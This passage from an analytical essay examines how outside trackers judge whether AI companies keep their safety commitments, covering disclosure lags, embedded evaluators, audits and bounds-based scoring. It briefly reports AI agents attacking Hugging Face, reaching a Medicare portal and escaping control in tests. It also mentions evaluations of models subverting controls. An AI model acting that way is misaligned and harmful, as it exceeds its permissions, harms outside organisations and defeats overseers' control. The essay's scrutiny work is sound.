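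Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think that openly dropping a commitment was better than keeping one Anthropic wouldn't follow. They still worry that the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal under the old policy, but a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead probably won't.

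Trackers can judge Anthropic more reliably against the Seoul Commitments than by its reputation. Anthropic explained its change at length, as the preamble to the commitments requires. But it also agreed in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case, and it can't withdraw from that commitment by editing its own policy. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments that remain. A fair entry would therefore include three points: the company withdrew its own pledge and gave reasons, its policy no longer clearly covers the extreme case in paragraph IV, and no weaker safeguards are known to have followed.

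### Shorter tests and late reports

Some practices change so gradually that no one can say when they changed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, instead of the months it had once given them. OpenAI said that automation and other efficiencies had made its tests quicker. Both accounts could be true without any change to OpenAI's framework, because a company can promise to test a model without promising how long the tests will take. Quicker tests aren't necessarily worse, but human testers often need time to discover what a model can do.

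OpenAI revised its framework in the same month. Besides removing persuasion, it dropped a rule against releasing models above "medium" risk and allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (those adapted through further training). OpenAI later admitted that outside tests ended after broad internal use had begun, but that doesn't show how long the testers had. Companies could show this by listing in each model report the dates when each outside tester gained access and had to stop.

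Late reports are easier to measure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card describing its safety tests 22 days later, on 16 April.

A similar gap appeared on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new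 model all along. If so, users had access to that model for seven days before Google published a safety report on it.

The delay was shorter in 2026, but two cases are too few to show a trend. A tracker could build a series from the release date and report date of every major model, since both are public. In California, publishing a report late may now violate state law as well as the company's commitment.

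### How long outsiders waited in 2026

For events inside companies, the first date is often missing. Four cases from 2026 give an idea of the detection lag:

| Event | Date | Disclosed | By whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | OpenAI, to the Australian government | 84 days |
| Google test incident | May | About 19 September | Google, by confirming it | About 16 to 20 weeks |
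| Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations | 23 July | 31 August | Anthropic, in a post | 39 days |
| OpenAI's earlier pause of an internal deployment | Before 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI, after the pause had ended | Unknown |

The first two are incidents and the last two are precautions, so the lag hides good conduct as well as bad. In August 2026, anyone assessing Anthropic from its published documents would have known that it had dropped its pause pledge, but not that it had just halted a whole category of tests. The company had reason to want credit for the halt but took more than five weeks to announce it, so slow disclosure is poor evidence that a company has something to hide.

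The lag between an incident and its disclosure also affects trackers that make no mistakes. Google's May incident happened before the evidence cutoff for FLI's summer index, but Google confirmed it more than two months after the index came out. With lags like those in the table, a verdict dated 1 October describes conduct only up to some point between mid-May and late August.

Typical lags are probably longer than that, because the table includes only events that someone has disclosed. It omits those that companies haven't disclosed yet or never will. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

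Companies can also publish a policy after it takes effect. In February 2026, Anthropic internally introduced a new policy on reporting breaches of its framework, which it posted publicly on 24 March. For several weeks, outsiders could read only the previous version, which no longer applied to staff.

### Journalists and employees

Journalists can learn of a change before the company announces it. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described private negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both had publicly supported the evaluators' independence the month before. Reuters' sources said that the companies made strict demands on 5 October and that Anthropic softened its position on 8 October. The story appeared the following week, sooner than any tracker that relies on documents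 could have reported the change.

But the sources were anonymous, and the companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. A tracker's staff should enter such a story as a claim, with the company's reply, until a document or named witness confirms it. Reporters also concentrate on a few well-known American companies, which can distort rankings.

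Employees see more of a company's practices than anyone else and see changes first, but they can lose their jobs for talking. In October OpenAI fired three employees, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make employees a less useful source at the company where outsiders have recently had the most questions.

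When employees' evidence becomes public depends largely on when they leave. After his dismissal, Balesni described how auditors had been negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. An employee who stays another three years may say nothing until then. There is also no reason to expect former employees of Alibaba or Naver to post about their employers in English on X.

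### Incident reports and court cases

An incident report can give dates and causes that nobody outside the company could reconstruct. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when unsure how significant an event was. That should shorten disclosure lags, at least at OpenAI.

But a company can only report what it has noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Such monitoring failures also make a company's record look cleaner than it is.

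The attack led to a lawsuit, which may reveal more than any voluntary report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies on testing. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, and that the company has refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, had notified the affected organisations, and was being singled out for a problem that every major lab had found.

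If the figure of 80 is right, the incidents that trackers can name are a small sample. A tracker could record the number as something the state says OpenAI admitted, but shouldn't count it as 80 broken promises, because an agent can escape a test without the company having broken a specific commitment. The allegation about internal policies is more relevant, and court proceedings might make those policies public, though that could take years and would cover only one company.

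### Outside testers

Outside testers can show what a model does, and sometimes that a company's own tests missed something, but they usually learn little about whether the company follows its framework. Even their findings on models are hard to generalise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make results meaningful beyond the specific settings of a test.

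Testers can learn more by investigating an incident on site. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit examined what had happened at OpenAI and published their findings in August, a month later. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often incomplete or wrong. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigation was fast and much better informed than a reading of public documents, but six days aren't enough to establish how a company normally behaves.

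METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Testers don't need to negotiate access to open-weight models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, ideally with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) says such evaluators can, among other things, verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. Trackers need this verification more than anything else, and since October companies have begun to do it.

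On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware and office space, and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may question publicly |
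| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Editorial control, but redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

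The terms at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which also reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The terms at OpenAI come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

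METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to what a tracker needs, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, though it will also publish some findings.

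The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is true of their main tasks, but some of the work comes close. Apollo Research will examine whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. A tracker could use both as evidence on specific promises.

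The evaluators' accounts of what they couldn't see may be just as useful. Transluce will publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A tracker's staff could log each refusal with its date, which would be much more informative than leaving the entry blank.

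The main weakness of these assessments is the assessors' limited independence. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and chooses which employees Apollo Research can speak to. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A tracker should record who paid for an assessment and who could redact the report.

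These reports will also take time. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and OpenAI can then review the draft and request redactions. All the arrangements in the table are at two companies. Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator when they signed the same White House accord in September, but the accord is voluntary and no companies outside the United States signed it.

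### Audits

An auditor compares a company's conduct over a period with a written standard, and can ask for internal records. Some auditing already happens privately. Williams and Freund report that a third party reviews Anthropic's compliance with its main procedural commitments every year, and since April the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A tracker's staff could ask Anthropic to publish the annual review's results, even if only as a list of commitments marked "met" or "not met".

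Illinois will require audits from 2028, and some members of Congress want to require independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. With annual audits, if a company stopped following a rule in January, an auditor might not report it until the following year. But the law would decide which companies auditors examine, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by declining to invite an auditor.

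An audit is also only as demanding as the document it checks the company against. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal duties, as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it. In financial auditing, by contrast, an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees that board. Until AI has something similar, a tracker that cites an audit should name the document and version the auditor used, and check whether it includes the company's public promises.

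## Who maintains the trackers

Searching Chinese websites, questioning companies and checking model reports against frameworks all take time, and volunteers wouldn't have much of it. The main trackers mostly don't depend on a few volunteers, though, despite a common claim that most trackers do. Of the seven makers in the table below, only one is an individual who started without funding, but he made two of the nine resources and has stopped updating both.

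The table adds AI Safety Claims and *Artificial Guarantees* to the resources compared earlier. *Artificial Guarantees* is a log by ControlAI, a campaign group, that compares what AI companies and their leaders have said with what they did. Some entries concern a change of tone rather than a broken commitment.

| Type of maker | Tracker | Who does the work | Paid? | Known funding | Last known update |
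|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Not at launch | None at launch | 15 September 2025 |
| Individual | AI Safety Claims | Zach Stein-Perlman | Not found | Not found | 1 September 2025 |
| Small nonprofit | Seoul Tracker and Watchtower | The Midas Project: one full-time employee and volunteers in late 2024, more posts advertised since | Partly, in 2024 | Individual donors, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Report of February 2025 (Seoul Tracker), events of February 2026 (Watchtower) |
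| Small nonprofit | SaferAI ratings | SaferAI's researchers | Presumably | Not found | July 2026 |
| Campaign group | Artificial Guarantees | ControlAI | Presumably | Not found | Not found |
| Larger institute | FLI AI Safety Index | FLI's staff and seven outside reviewers | Staff presumably, reviewers not found | Donations | July 2026 |
| Larger institute | METR's list of safety policies | METR's staff | Presumably | Donations | December 2025 |
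| Academic team | White House scoring | Two scorers and their colleagues | Not found | Not found | August 2025, single edition |

A few people, not all of them volunteers, probably maintain the trackers. METR has enough staff to place six of them at Anthropic, but updating its list of policies is unlikely to be anyone's full-time job.

The Midas Project shows how a tracker can move from relying on volunteers to paying staff. In late 2024 its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only full-time employee. With volunteers and less than $25,000, he had run several campaigns and built a platform for monitoring changes in safety policies. His largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* names Jaan Tallinn as the source of the money. Johnston was trying to raise another $119,000.

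The Midas Project later advertised two salaried posts, a *Program Manager* at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a full-time *Research Specialist* at $125,000, whose work includes tracking policy changes. The second salary alone is more than Johnston was trying to raise in 2024. The advertisements don't prove that the group filled the posts, but it no longer looks like a volunteer project.

The Midas Project's researchers also have other work. The research specialist would also investigate conflicts of interest and failures of corporate governance. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) cited research by The Midas Project on Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by parts of the AI industry. Such work may well be a better use of a small staff's time than updating the Seoul Tracker. In February 2025 The Midas Project planned to keep the tracker current for the foreseeable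 future, but the latest report found is from that month.

### The end of AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in spring 2024 without funding or an organisation behind him, although someone else did most of the web development. He was spending most of his time on it and already wanted to find an institution to host it. One commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* wrote that people had discussed the idea for a while, but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making the site.

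Stein-Perlman added pages on companies' commitments, integrity and lobbying within a few months. His newsletter's archive then has a gap from 4 November 2024 to 18 April 2025, which includes the deadline for the Seoul promise. He commented on new frameworks elsewhere during that period, but a reader who relied on the newsletter would have missed those comments.

On 26 May 2025 he replaced the scorecard. He had redone the content from scratch, and Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had designed the new site. At about the same time he announced AI Safety Claims, a separate website on whether companies' test results support what they say about their models' dangerous capabilities. It was in beta, and he expected to add much more in June.

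Stein-Perlman kept publishing through the summer and then stopped. The notice on the front page, which survives in an unofficial copy, reads "as of September 2025, I'm no longer maintaining this website". He adds that he may return or hand the site to someone else, but gives no reason for stopping. His later posts are about donations, and his profile now describes his work as research for longtermist philanthropy, which aims to benefit the distant future. It lists AI Lab Watch as a previous project. Searches found no successor to either site.

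### Old scores that look current

The copy of the front page still shows percentages for seven companies. One scores 70% on safety research, and none scores above 5% on protecting its model weights from the most capable thieves. None of the numbers has a date beside it, so a reader who overlooks the notice, or sees a score quoted elsewhere, could easily mistake them for this year's.

Most of the documents behind the scores have changed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks by July 2026. The weights are also out of date, because Stein-Perlman based them partly on how important each criterion "currently" was for safety, a judgement he made in 2025. Even a company that had changed nothing since then might deserve a different overall score.

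Outdated statements can make companies look worse than they are, as well as better. In May 2025, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* stated that xAI did not test its models for dangerous capabilities. xAI published its first model card that August. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticized xAI's tests for large gaps, such as the lack of data on AI research and development. Those gaps are bad, but they aren't the same as having no tests.

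Directories make the problem worse. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page still listed the newsletter as "Active" and weekly nine months after its last issue. The newsletter had published 20 issues in about two years.

### Trackers that share evidence

Trackers often reuse each other's work. FLI's Summer 2026 index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own ratings. For technical safety research, FLI started from AI Lab Watch's list of publications. That list was no longer being updated, so FLI's staff added later research, along with research from companies AI Lab Watch had never covered. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, helped FLI assess whistleblowing policies.

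This saves a lot of work, and FLI is open about it, but it makes agreement between two trackers weaker evidence. Suppose a company is as likely as not to have a policy, and a tracker's staff would miss an existing policy 10% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance that there is no policy rises from 50% to 91%. If a second team with the same error rate runs its own search and also finds nothing, the chance rises to 99%. If the second team instead copies the first team's evidence, the chance stays at 91%, however many trackers repeat the result.

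FLI gathered newer evidence and surveyed the companies, so its agreement with SaferAI counts for more than if it had only copied SaferAI's work, but less than if the two assessments were fully independent.

FLI also left all the scoring to its own reviewers, who were free to disagree if SaferAI read a vague passage too generously. They could still easily miss a document that SaferAI had overlooked. Their ranking differs from SaferAI's: SaferAI's December 2025 study put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-. Some of that difference may come from newer versions of the frameworks.

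The reviewers' independence is limited because they graded frameworks under SaferAI's four headings and may not have considered subjects outside them. Only one of the seven reviewers was new in 2026, so agreement between two editions of the index partly reflects the same people's repeated judgments.

Before treating two trackers as separate confirmation, a reader should check who made each one and where its evidence came from. The same person made AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, so a company's poor marks on both reflect one person's judgment.

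### What a small staff means for the method

Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of the marks. Someone working alone must face about as many doubtful cases, but has no second set of marks to reveal them. Stein-Perlman acknowledged this, calling his scores and weights largely judgement calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant, and got no answer in the thread.

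Readers can do part of a second scorer's job. After the 2024 launch, they pointed out that some criteria penalised any company that released its model weights, even if it had first assessed the risk properly. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. But readers comment on whatever they happen to notice, mostly in the first few days, so they are a poor substitute for someone who checks every mark.

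Few trackers with one or two staff will have someone who can judge documents in Chinese.

Legal costs can also hurt a small organisation much more than a large company. Johnston said in 2024 that some institutional funders found his group hard to support because its adversarial work carried legal and reputational risks. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group and other nonprofits, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. An individual without a lawyer has good reason to write "we found no evidence" even when "the company broke its promise" would be justified.

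### What one person can do better

The most obvious advantage of working alone is speed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, Stein-Perlman read the safety report and added a page about it to AI Safety Claims within about a week. Wang and colleagues used a much more careful method and published eight months after they stopped collecting evidence.

A single expert may also notice things that a checklist would miss. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and that an earlier Claude model scored 21%. Stein-Perlman remembered that METR had got 51% from the earlier model. So the scores seemed to depend far more on how the testers ran the model than on which of the two models they ran, and Anthropic's result was weak evidence of what Claude 3.7 could do. Anthropic had warned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but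 hadn't explained the gap. It would still have earned the point on a yes-or-no indicator such as "reports results of dangerous capability tests".

He could also be blunt. He titled one post "xAI's new safety framework is dreadful". An institute that negotiates with AI companies for access has more to lose by offending them, and might hesitate to print such a title. The Midas Project tries to protect the same freedom to criticize through a funding rule. According to its donation page, it takes no direct contributions from the companies it monitors or from their leaders, and it may refuse other gifts that could compromise its independence.

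For a log of leads and criticisms, these advantages probably outweigh the risk of one person's bias, because readers can check each entry. They are less likely to outweigh it for percentage scores, which each combine dozens of judgements. Someone who runs a tracker alone could publish the entries without the scores, or pay a second person to score a sample of 50 indicators and report how often the two agreed.

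### Automated page monitoring

Software can check whether a web page has changed, which is the dullest part of the work. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection, from a lab at the University of Bremen, has recorded the terms of generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. It covers 56 texts from 12 services, all in English.

ConductAtlas, a commercial service with a free archive, lists 59 AI platforms and 9,467 provisions. According to its *AI & SaaS intelligence* page, the software saves a copy of each document every day and calculates a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy. It then compares the new version with the old one clause by clause, labels each change by severity, and alerts paying customers.

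Neither service was built around safety commitments. Most changes in ConductAtlas's feed concern privacy, payment and legal disputes, and its severity labels suit a business customer. In October 2026 it rated xAI's new dispute rules "high" and a restructuring of Anthropic's Usage Policy "medium", but someone tracking safety promises would probably reverse those ratings. Coverage is also uneven. Google DeepMind's entry reads "monitoring pending" and records no provisions, and Meta, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai aren't listed.

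People still have to maintain the software. Open Terms Archive asks contributors to restore tracking of pages it can no longer record, add new texts, and write memos explaining what a change means. A page that fails to load could look unchanged, so a tracker should show the date it last copied the page successfully.

The software's larger limit is that it doesn't decide whether a company broke its promise. Someone still has to judge whether the new wording is weaker and whether the company has properly explained the change. Even so, a tracker with one employee would benefit from the software, because collection costs little and the employee can spend the time saved on these judgements.

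### Planning for the maker's departure

Most of what keeps an abandoned tracker usable has to be in place before its maker leaves.

First, each mark should show when someone last checked it and which version of the document they read. "Anthropic, version 2.2 of its policy, checked 1 September 2025" would still be true in 2030, whereas "Anthropic: 44%" becomes misleading as soon as the policy changes. The tracker should also keep an archived copy of every source, because companies move and delete pages.

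The data should be published under a licence that lets others reuse it. When a reader asked Stein-Perlman for a version with adjustable weights, he put the scores in a spreadsheet. Some totals were a point higher than on the site, probably because the site rounded down. Open data can therefore help people find errors while the maker is still there to fix them. It also lets someone else continue part of the work without taking on the whole site, as FLI did with the list of safety research.

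A successor is harder to arrange. Stein-Perlman was looking for an institutional home when he launched AI Lab Watch, and 16 months later he could still say only that he might hand it over. A maker could instead arrange at the start for a named institute or university lab to take the domain and the data if updates stop for six months. The host wouldn't have to continue the scoring. Keeping the archive online and answering corrections would cost far less than a researcher's salary.

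Finally, when updates stop, every page needs a notice beside the scores. Stein-Perlman posted one on his front page, but a maker who falls ill or loses interest may never write it. The site could automatically grey out any mark that nobody has confirmed for six months and replace the overall score with the date of the last check.

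## How the gaps distort judgements of which firms keep their word

Every gap described so far leaves a tracker with promises that nobody outside the company can check. How these promises affect the verdict on a company depends on how the tracker's makers score missing evidence. Invented companies show this most easily, because we can decide in advance how honest they are.

### Two invented companies

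Suppose that companies A and B each made 20 promises. A kept 16 and broke 4, and outsiders can check all 20. B kept only 10 and broke 10, but outsiders can check just 5 of its promises, of which it kept 4 and broke 1. Three common methods give three different results:

| Method | A | B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation log (breaches found) | 4 | 1 | B |
| Rubric that gives 0 for silence | 80% | 20% | A, by a wide margin |
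| Share kept among promises outsiders can check | 80% | 80% | Neither |
| Truth | 80% | 50% | A |

The rubric ranks A and B correctly only by luck. Suppose a third company, C, kept 18 of its 20 promises, but outsiders can check only 5, all of which it kept. C has the best record of the three, yet the rubric gives it 25%, far below A. The log ranks C correctly because it has no entries for C, but it wrongly ranks B ahead of A.

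A more careful method is to work out the bounds on B's score. Outsiders know that B kept 4 promises. If it broke all 15 that they can't check, its score is 4 out of 20, or 20%. If it kept all 15, its score is 19 out of 20, or 95%. A's 80% lies between the two, so the evidence doesn't settle which company has the better record. B would be ahead of A if it had kept at least 13 of the 15 hidden promises. (It kept 6, but outsiders don't know that.)

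A tracker's staff could settle the question without checking all 15. If they found four more breaches, B could have kept at most 15 promises, or 75%, so A would be ahead.

### Why logs favour secrecy and rubrics favour openness

Violation logs tend to favour secretive companies, because revealing a broken promise adds an entry and revealing a kept one changes nothing. Rubrics that give 0 for silence tend to favour open companies instead, since a company gains a point by revealing a kept promise and loses nothing by revealing a broken one.

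The third method leaves out promises that outsiders can't check, so a company looks more reliable if it reveals evidence of the promises it kept and hides evidence of the ones it broke.

A large enough difference in conduct can outweigh these tendencies. B breaks half its promises, so outsiders who could check a random ten would expect to find five breaches, and the log would correctly rank B behind A. A log is also a reasonable way to compare companies that are about equally open.

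Both effects probably apply to OpenAI. It came first in the White House study and is also one of the four companies in Gallagher's account of disputed and broken commitments. Its long reports on its models earn points in a rubric and give critics something to check against its framework.

Reading a log and a rubric together can help. A company with few log entries and a high rubric score has probably behaved well, and one with many entries and a high score is open but has failings. But a company with few entries and a low score could be like B or C.

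### The formula for the bounds

Economists face the same problem when some people don't answer a survey. The econometrician Charles Manski has worked on it since the late 1980s, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method for readers outside economics. Applied to a tracker, it needs four quantities:

- *s* is the share of a company's promises that outsiders can check.
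- *k* is the share it kept among the promises they can check.
- *h* is the share it kept among the promises they can't check.
- *T* is the share it kept among all its promises, which is what readers want to know.

The overall share is the average of the other two, weighted by how many promises fall into each group:

*T* = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

The evidence gives *s* and *k* but nothing about *h*, except that it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds:

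*s* × *k* ≤ *T* ≤ *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*)

For company B, *s* is 0.25 and *k* is 0.8, so *T* lies between 0.20 and 0.95. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − *s*, the share of promises that outsiders can't check. Here that is 75 percentage points.

The other methods use the same quantities. The rubric score is *s* × *k*, and for a company with *N* promises the log contains *N* × *s* × (1 − *k*) entries. Both fall as *s* falls, so a lower *s* makes a company look better in a log and worse in a rubric.

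Molinari's review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls these "worst case bounds", because they assume nothing about the missing data and so give the widest range that fits the evidence. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow them, because a bigger sample also has more missing answers. Manski distinguishes this problem from sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows. If a tracker's staff doubled B's list to 40 promises and could still check only a quarter of them, the bounds would be just as far apart.

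Assumptions can narrow the bounds, but readers may not accept them. Reporting 80% for B, based only on the promises outsiders can check, assumes that *h* equals *k*. Statisticians call this "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful for companies, which choose much of what outsiders see.

A weaker assumption is that B kept its hidden promises no more often than its visible ones. B's overall rate is then between 20% and 80%, so B can at best tie with A. This assumption is plausible if most of the evidence comes from B's own publications, since companies like to publish good news. If most of it comes from leaks and lawsuits, which usually reveal bad news, it may be more plausible that B kept its hidden promises at least as often as its visible ones. B's rate would then be between 80% and 95%, at least as high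 as A's. So the same five observations can support either ranking, depending on what the tracker's makers assume about the other 15 promises.

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A tracker should therefore first print the bounds that require no assumptions. It can then add a narrower range if it states the required assumption alongside.

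Combining two trackers can also narrow the range. Suppose a second tracker looks at the same 20 promises and finds that B kept 2 and broke 6, which gives a range of 10% to 70%. If both trackers are right, the true share kept must lie in both ranges, so between 20% and 70%. If they reached verdicts on entirely different promises, pooling their evidence gives 6 kept, 7 broken and 7 unknown, or 30% to 65%, which puts B clearly behind A. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one tracker would have made a mistake, or the two would have read the promises differently.

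### What the 17% for weight security can mean

The White House study's 17% average for weight security comes from 8 of 48 possible points. If the eleven companies that scored zero on all three indicators kept their promises but published nothing about it, crediting them would add 33 points and raise the total to 41 of 48, or about 85%.

The true upper bound is above 85%, because that figure counts the seven points missed by the other five companies as real failures, though they resemble the other missing points. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic no point for limiting staff access because its policy described access controls without specifying that they covered the weights. Amazon missed a point because the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme specific to its Nova models. Neither finding is evidence that the company broke its commitment. If all 40 missing points reflect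 silence, the upper bound is 100%, and readers can learn very little from a range of 17% to 100% about how well the companies protect their weights.

The detailed marks also show why the study has another average for weight security, 22.9%. In the full version, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. The 17% average counts Palantir as zero, so the scoring of one company to which the promise hardly applied changes the average by about six percentage points. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 18%.

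The low figure is still the right one to report when the question is about disclosure. "At the end of 2024, researchers found adequate public evidence for 17% of the promised protections" is accurate and needs no bounds. The low figure is also right when companies promised to publish something, as they did at Seoul, because not publishing it breaks the promise.

The White House study contains promises of both kinds. Seven of its 30 indicators concern public reporting, where companies averaged 64%, and a zero there is close to a broken promise (though the researchers could have overlooked a document). The other 23 mostly concern practices that a company could follow without telling anyone. Separating the two groups gives bounds for each company:

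| Company | Points earned | Reporting points missed | Other points missed | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 2 | 3 | 83% to 93% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 0 | 6 | 80% to 100% |
| Google | 23 | 1 | 6 | 77% to 97% |
| Meta | 20 | 2 | 8 | 67% to 93% |
| Apple | 4 | 6 | 20 | 13% to 80% |

OpenAI's lowest possible score is higher than Apple's highest, so OpenAI did better than Apple. The sixteen companies make 120 pairs, and this is the only pair the evidence is enough to rank. OpenAI came first in the study, but it may not have done better than Anthropic. Anthropic earned every point for public reporting and missed points only for things outsiders may not have been able to see.

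This calculation is generous to the companies, because some of the other zeros probably are real failures. A programme to train students in AI, for example, would be hard to run without anyone noticing. Going through the published justifications one by one could narrow the ranges and settle more pairs.

The low figure can also be a sensible basis for a decision. Suppose a customer has to choose between companies A and B and cares only about which keeps its promises. If the customer chooses A but B's true score is 95%, A falls short of B by 15 points. If the customer chooses B but its true score is 20%, B falls short of A by 60 points. Manski recommends choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest, a rule called minimax regret, which here means choosing A. The customer can follow this rule without believing that B broke its promises. This is probably the best argument for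 penalising silence, but it concerns whom to trust with a contract, and a tracker shouldn't present the result as a finding about what B did.

### Companies that answered FLI's survey

Openness and good scores go together in the Future of Life Institute's index. In the Summer 2026 edition, the five companies that answered its survey averaged 1.83 and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Every company that answered ranked above every company that didn't. The same was true in the Winter 2025 edition, where the averages were 1.87 and 1.03.

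| Company | Winter 2025 | Answered | Summer 2026 | Answered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Yes | 2.66 | Yes | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Yes | 2.28 | Yes | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Yes | 2.01 | Yes | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | No | 1.32 | Yes | +0.22 |
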